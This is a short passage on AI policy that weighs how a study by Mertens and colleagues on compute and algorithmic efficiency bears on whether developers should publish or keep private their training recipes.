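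Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains most of the performance at the frontier, which advocates of openness could use to argue that recipes matter less than companies claim. Advocates of secrecy could cite the same study's results for smaller models, where better methods greatly reduced the compute needed. Among major developers, the least compute that reached a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period studied. These results favour publishing more if the main worry is a race between the richest companies, but favour keeping the recipes private if it is that small groups will acquire dangerous abilities.
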